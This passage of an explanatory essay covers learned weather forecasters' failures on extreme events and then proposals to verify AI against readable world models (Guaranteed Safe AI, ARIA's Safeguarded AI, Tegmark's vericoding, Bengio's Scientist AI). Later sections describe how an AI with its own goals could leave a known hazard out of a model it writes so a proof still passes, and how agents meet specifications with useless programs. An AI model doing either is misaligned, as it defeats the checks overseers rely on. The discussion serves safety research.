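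The training data still contained many winter storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, so it included pressures that low but not the kind of storm that produces them in the tropics. Networks whose training data lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean region did much better in that region. In the western Pacific, they matched the fully trained networks on 3 of 13 storms. They could evidently apply what they had learned from strong cyclones elsewhere. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines a possible real example, the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024, for which learned models could draw on similar events elsewhere.

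Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. In a strong cyclone, the inward push of the pressure should balance the outward effects of the wind's circular motion and the Earth's rotation. This balance held in ERA5, but it failed within about 200 kilometres of the centre in the networks' forecasts, including those of networks that predicted the storms' strength well. The missing balance therefore can't be the main reason the other networks predicted strength poorly.

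This is the clearest evidence that a learned forecaster can fail outside its training data, but it comes from one older design. Later systems do better on strong cyclones when their training includes them. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared three learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the two operational ones improved on the IFS ensemble more near cyclones than over the whole globe. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system that also trained on a database of past cyclones. Its forecasts of track, strength and size were on average as good as those that leading operational models made at least a day later. So neither learning from data nor using a coarse grid inevitably makes forecast storms too weak. But neither study withheld the strongest storms from training, so they don't overturn Sun and colleagues' result.

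### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three networks (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the IFS's single high-resolution forecast. To find events outside the training data without retraining anything, they identified every place and time in 2020 at which ERA5 values exceeded the local record for that month, set between 1979 and 2017. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave can account for thousands of heat records.

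The networks were usually more accurate than HRES across all weather, but HRES was better at forecasting record-breaking weather at almost every range, especially in the first few days. The networks predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks have a structural problem with extrapolation, probably because they lack physical laws.

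Two studies from October 2026 dispute this: *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026). Both point out that such networks learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 37, 39 or 41°C and the record is 40°C. The network would forecast the average, 39°C. It would never predict a record, and whenever one occurred its forecast would be 2°C too low, even if it modelled the atmosphere perfectly. A single physics run lands on one of the three values, so it predicts records about as often as they happen.

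This explains the missing records, but not why HRES made smaller errors when records were broken. On a day that reaches 41°C, a run picked at random from the three would be 4 degrees too low, 2 degrees too low or correct, so on average it would also be 2 degrees too low. HRES must have had better information, a tendency to forecast too high, or an advantage from how the researchers made the comparison.

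The choice of reference data does seem to affect the result. Zhang and colleagues mainly judged the networks against ERA5 and HRES against its own analyses. Van Velthoven and colleagues judged all the two-day forecasts against the same data. On heat and cold records, the networks had smaller errors than HRES when ERA5 was the standard, but larger errors when the HRES analyses were. HRES was more accurate on observed wind records with either standard. The original conclusion therefore looks fairly secure for the strength of record winds, but not for temperature.

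Both new studies then compared ensembles, which can assign a probability to a record without predicting it outright. Wessel and colleagues used heat records over land in 2022. The middle column of the table gives the share of these records that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, for forecasts made up to five days ahead.

| Ensemble | Records missed entirely | Improvement in record probabilities, 3 days ahead |
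|---|---|---|
| IFS | 39–45% | baseline |
| IFS with a statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen (learned) | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 9–17% | 24% |

A correction fitted to past errors removes most of the physics-based ensemble's complete misses, but the learned ensembles still give better probabilities.

Van Velthoven and colleagues scored the part of each forecast that went beyond the old record, counting both false alarms and misses. Two days ahead, four learned ensembles beat the IFS ensemble by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. At ten days, their advantage was 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind at two days, three were 16–19% better than the IFS ensemble, and the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. When forecasts were scored against the IFS's analyses instead of ERA5, three of the four generally lost their advantage at the heat record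 itself, though most regained it for temperatures further above the record.

Better scores also didn't always mean better forecasts of the records that occurred. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in score for heat two days ahead came from cases where no record was set, because it had given a record less probability. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it is a different skill from anticipating a heatwave.

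These studies are good evidence that learned forecasters can predict weather beyond local records. They don't show that a network can forecast weather unlike anything in its training data, because weather that sets a record in one town may be ordinary in another. Sun and colleagues' networks could transfer what they had learned from one ocean to another, but they failed on kinds of storms that were missing from the training data for every region.

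### What daily forecasts can and can't separate

Operational weather forecasting provides evidence about networks that laboratory tests can't. A network produces its forecast before the weather happens, so it can't have memorised the answer. Every day, weather services check these forecasts against measurements from around the world, in conditions that no experimenter chose. People also use the forecasts in part to decide whether to evacuate a coast. By this standard, the learned forecasting models clearly hold a great deal of usable knowledge about the atmosphere.

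It is much harder to tell why a particular forecaster succeeds or fails. AIFS and the IFS start from the same state but differ in their grids and in how they were built. WeatherNext 2 trained on more recent years than its learned competitors and on the IFS's analyses as well as ERA5, so its good results may come from its data as much as its design. When a network underestimates a storm's strength, the cause might be a lack of similar storms in training, training that rewards average forecasts, a coarse grid or a missing physical law. Sun and colleagues isolated the effect of missing storms by changing only the training data. To isolate the effect of a missing law, researchers would have to train the same network with and without the law built in, using the same data with the strongest storms removed.

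The training data also make it hard to tell how much a network has discovered independently, because ERA5 already reflects the equations of a physics-based model, including its approximations for clouds and turbulence. Wessel and colleagues mention that the first networks to forecast directly from observations are now emerging. If such a network used no ERA5 data or IFS analysis at any stage and still turned the wind correctly around Hakim and Masanam's motionless low, it would have learned the effect of the Earth's rotation from observations.

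## Proposals to check AI systems against a written model

Pangu-Weather correctly predicts how wind turns around a low-pressure system, but nobody can identify where its weights represent the Earth's rotation. Because held models are hard to read, several researchers have proposed relying on published ones wherever a mistake could be dangerous. A network could stay unreadable as long as people could check what it does, or the programs it writes, against a model they can read.

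### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such proposals. Each has three parts:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The *safety specification* states which of those effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* is a procedure that produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a limit on the probability that it won't.

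Without a world model, people can only check rules about which outputs may follow which inputs. A machine that makes DNA to order can obey a rule against printing certain listed sequences without such a model, but checking a rule against helping anyone make a pathogen requires a model of how molecules cause disease.

The verifier doesn't need an explanation of why the AI chose an action. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a readable world model may be much easier to get than a readable decision-maker, though they add that which is easier will depend on the field. Their example is chess, whose rules are far simpler than any program that plays it well. Anyone can learn the rules AlphaZero plays by, but nobody has written down the concepts that grandmasters tried to learn from it.

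### A proof about a staircase

Suppose the walker on five squares is a cleaning robot and square 5 is the edge of a staircase. The world model is the published rule, s′ = s + a. The safety specification is that the robot must never be on square 5. A neural network takes the number of the current square as input and chooses the move, and it always chooses the same move for a given square.

The robot starts on square 1, and each move changes its square by at most one, so it can reach square 5 only by moving right from square 4. The verifier runs the network on square 4 and gets "left", which proves that the robot will never reach the stairs. The proof doesn't require inspecting the network's activations.

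Suppose the network chooses "right" on squares 1, 2 and 3, so the robot soon alternates between 3 and 4. Someone has polished the floor, and one right move in a hundred now carries the robot two squares, which takes it over the edge if it starts from square 3. Half its moves are right moves from square 3, so its chance of lasting another 100 moves is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The proof contains no mistake, but it applies only to the unpolished floor.

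Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model will stay safe for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, this is only 37%, which is lower than the robot's real chance because it treats every error as a disaster. For ε = 0.0001 it is 99%. But the proof doesn't supply ε, so someone has to estimate it by watching robots move. They would need to see about 30,000 moves without an error, on floors like the one where the robot will work, to be 95% confident that ε is below 0.0001. Dalrymple and colleagues criticise ordinary safety testing for depending on this kind of similarity, but their own guarantee depends on it too. The advantage is that people can reuse a well-tested floor model for every new robot.

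Another option is to write that a right move carries the robot one *or* two squares, without saying how often each happens. The verifier must then allow for both, so it rejects any network that moves right from square 3 or 4. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this approach for human behaviour, which is too complicated to predict in detail. The drawback is that the robot can now reach square 4 only by slipping, so the square will usually stay dirty.

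### Six grades of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to build it.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the program |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed |
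| 3 | Causal models, perhaps written with an AI's help, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models that someone has proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

Pangu-Weather would be a Level 1 model if someone used it to check a plan. The robot's rule could reach Level 3, since an expert could audit it in a minute and might ask about the polish. Few useful specifications could meet Level 5. "Never choose right on square 4" could, because it concerns only the network's output, but "Never fall down the stairs" couldn't, because the floor tilts in some possible world.

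One system can use strict models of its own sensors and looser models of the people around it. Engineers already write models by hand for some aircraft controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect that an AI would have to learn or write the model of an economy or an ecosystem.

### What became of the British programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded work on these ideas with £59 million through Safeguarded AI, a programme directed by Dalrymple. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its backers hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

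The programme has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the project. General-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into software tools for writing models and checking proofs. It also cancelled a second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Nora Ammann is now the director and Dalrymple a technical advisor.

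The programme's revised thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now starts with cybersecurity and is due to finish at the end of 2027. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* page showed that ARIA was still offering money for cybersecurity work, while some of its theory projects had closed.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because a program's world consists largely of other programs, and people have already defined what those should do. An earlier American programme also showed that the method could work there, when its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including attacks on a manned helicopter. But the change means that ARIA will produce less evidence, at least for now, about whether people can write good enough models of messier things. One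 team in ARIA's earlier phase interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug companies' supply chains in order to model them, which suggests how much work such models take.

### Tegmark's conjecture

The physicist Max Tegmark, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, would prefer not to deploy the most powerful networks at all. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposed using them to discover knowledge and algorithms, and then to write these out as ordinary software with a proof that it works. He said that if Yoshua Bengio invented a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to program it and then verify the program, rather than put him on board to steer.

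People would write the specification and run a small proof checker, which according to Tegmark takes only about 300 lines of Python. They wouldn't have to read the program or the proof. Checking each step of a proof is routine, even when finding the proof is extremely hard.

The plan depends on how much of its knowledge a network can export as code. Tegmark pointed out that cats can't write programs, while people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into code. He conjectured that this fraction grows with intelligence, so that a superintelligent network would be very good at this.

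He also reported how often language models succeed at *vericoding*, which means writing a program and a proof from a formal specification. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust (with the verification tool Verus) and 27% in Lean. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) measured these rates in *A benchmark for vericoding*. They usually gave each model five attempts at a task and showed it the error messages after each failure. The rates aren't directly comparable, because well over half of the Lean tasks came from a collection that wasn't used for the other two languages.

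Tegmark also said that the success rate at the easier job of proving existing programs correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that 96% is the share of tasks solved by at least one of several models. The best single model solved about 89%.

Newer results are better, though they use different tests. *WybeCoder* (2026) raised the success rate on a set of Lean problems from 15% to 55% with a small computing budget. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports that training with feedback from a verifier raised success on unseen Dafny problems from 66.1% to 93.5%. Most of these problems involve short programs. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 43 larger Lean projects, each with several connected modules. The best agent fully solved 27 of them,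 and 10 were not solved by any agent.

### Why success rates don't test the conjecture

In one vericoding task, the model receives two lists of 0s and 1s that represent binary numbers and must write a program that returns their sum in the same form. A model can pass by coding the school method of carrying. But Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't seem to add that way internally. If it passed this task, its program would be correct and useful, but it wouldn't describe how the network itself adds.

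Tegmark could reply that this doesn't matter, since the aim is software people can trust and the school method is better anyway. That is a fair reply for addition, which was already in textbooks, but not for knowledge found only in the network, such as AlphaZero's concepts, which is the most important kind to extract under his plan.

The rates also don't measure how many skills a network has but can't export. If one network can export 10 of its 100 skills as code and its successor can export 30 of 1,000, the successor exports three times as many skills but a smaller fraction of its total, 3% instead of 10%. A better test would use tasks that networks do well and no written program does. Researchers would ask increasingly capable networks to write programs for these tasks, and measure how much of each network's performance its program matched.

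The comparison between cats and people supports the conjecture only weakly, because greater skill doesn't always make knowledge easier for people to state. Clancey found that physicians couldn't justify medical rules they followed every day.

Proving a program correct also requires a formal specification, which some tasks lack. People can specify a sorted list in one line, but nobody has a formal specification for recognising a friend's face. Even if a network one day exported its knowledge of faces as a readable program, there would be no specification to prove it correct against. Much of the knowledge Polanyi called tacit has no formal specification either.

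### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, proposes to keep using a network but to train it differently. His Scientist AI would take a statement Y and some context X, and estimate

P(Y | X, D),

the probability that Y is true, given the context and all the training data D. The statements would be in ordinary language, so people could ask about things that nobody has directly observed.

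Ordinary text contains many errors and lies, so Bengio would first rewrite it by a process he calls *truthification*. A proven theorem X becomes "X is true", while a claim X in a tweet or even a scientific paper becomes "someone wrote X", which is true even if X is false. Users would ask their questions in the "X is true" form to get what the evidence supports rather than what a person would write. Few statements are certain enough to be rewritten in that form, so the AI would also have to consider "X is true" as a possible explanation for why someone wrote X.

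In the problem of the diamond in the vault, training penalises an honest translator whenever a thief has fooled the owners. Bengio's version would change the owners' label to "the owners wrote that the diamond is safe". That is true even if the diamond has gone, so training wouldn't penalise an AI for thinking it had.

Bengio imagines the AI sorting statements into true, false and unknown. He argues that, with enough data and computing power, it would learn to be confident only about statements that follow from what it was given, so its confident answers would be right. It might still answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer, and Bengio doesn't claim that this would reveal everything the AI knows. Future harm is rarely certain, so users would ask whether the probability of harm lies in a range such as 0.90 to 0.95. Given the data, that statement is either true or false. A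 safety system could then block any action unless the AI was confident that the probability of harm was below some limit.

If the argument works, nobody needs to read the network's activations. But it describes what happens as data and computing power grow without limit, and gives no guarantee for a network with finite training. Asked which part was most likely to prove difficult, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of statements would drift. The network might come to use "the diamond is in the vault" to mean "the cameras show a diamond". If both are true in every certified example, training can't correct the change, and the original problem returns. Bengio suggests testing whether the AI uses statements as an ordinary language model would. That should catch large changes in meaning, though perhaps not one that shows up only when a thief has fooled everybody.

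Bengio also argues that a predictor trained this way is unlikely to develop goals and bias its answers to achieve them. If one move in 100 is good in Go and a player must find 100 good moves, random play succeeds with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. He thinks predictors that manipulate people successfully are similarly rare. Rarity alone is weak protection, because strong Go programs are just as rare and training still produces them. His other condition, that training must never reward a prediction for its effects on the world, matters more.

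### Whether a readable model can be rich enough

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough for guaranteed safe AI. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. Second, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least makes them visible. Third, an AI that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible.

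The last reply suggests that an accurate model could exist inside an AI, which is roughly what Richens and colleagues proved for agents with many goals, but the proposal needs a model that people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that readability and accuracy may conflict, particularly for human behaviour, and doubt that anyone could write a model of people that has both. They propose allowing for a range of behaviour, as the cautious floor model did. If the range is wide enough, though, the verifier may reject everything useful. For example, if a household robot's model allows for people doing anything, it would be impossible to prove that nobody will trip over the robot.

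In weather forecasting, learned models now beat the IFS on many measures, so a planner who insisted on a written model would often have to accept worse forecasts.

### When an AI writes the model

If people can't write a large enough model themselves, an AI will have to write much of it, and the model it writes may differ from the one that guides its own behaviour. For guaranteed safe AI, this difference doesn't matter in itself, because the verifier checks the system's actions against the written model regardless of what the system predicts internally. Tegmark's plan avoids the problem in a similar way, since only the exported program runs.

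The difference between the written model and the AI's own model matters when the written one is wrong and the AI's is better. An AI that had learned about the polish could still leave it out and write s′ = s + a for the cleaning robot, through carelessness or because it had goals of its own, and the proof would succeed anyway. Human experts would have to notice the omission in a model that might be millions of lines long.

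Dalrymple and colleagues propose watching the system while it runs and switching to a safe backup if events contradict the model. This would help with many errors, but it probably wouldn't save the cleaning robot. The robot moves right from squares 1 and 2 only once each before it starts alternating between 3 and 4. It has a 98% chance of not slipping on those two moves, and after that its first slip takes it down the stairs. Testing the robot on a flat, polished floor first would be safer.

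### What the model leaves out

A proof can't show that its world model is complete. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every effect relevant to the specification, but people have to judge whether it does. They mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs didn't cover. They propose extending the proofs to chips and sensors, and using devices that reveal tampering. Each extension removes some gaps, but the list of assumptions still has to stop somewhere, as it did when Clancey tried to explain his medical rules.

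Specifications have gaps as well. The one for adding binary numbers would accept a program that put a thousand zeros at the end of every answer, because the zeros don't change the answer's value. *P³* (2026) reports that AI agents sometimes meet a specification with a program far too slow to use, because the specification set no limit on running time. Bursuc and colleagues found a few specifications that a trivial program could satisfy, and *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes checks for conditions that are always true.

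Defenders of written models usually argue that a written assumption is easier to challenge than one buried in a network. That seems right for assumptions that somebody wrote down, but the robot's model never stated that the floor was not polished, and a reader would notice the omission only by thinking of polish. Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to meet or that a reference program was wrong, and these proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had overlooked. However, such proofs can find only conflicts among things that people have written. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and ARIA now spends part of its money on tools that help people look for what is missing from them.
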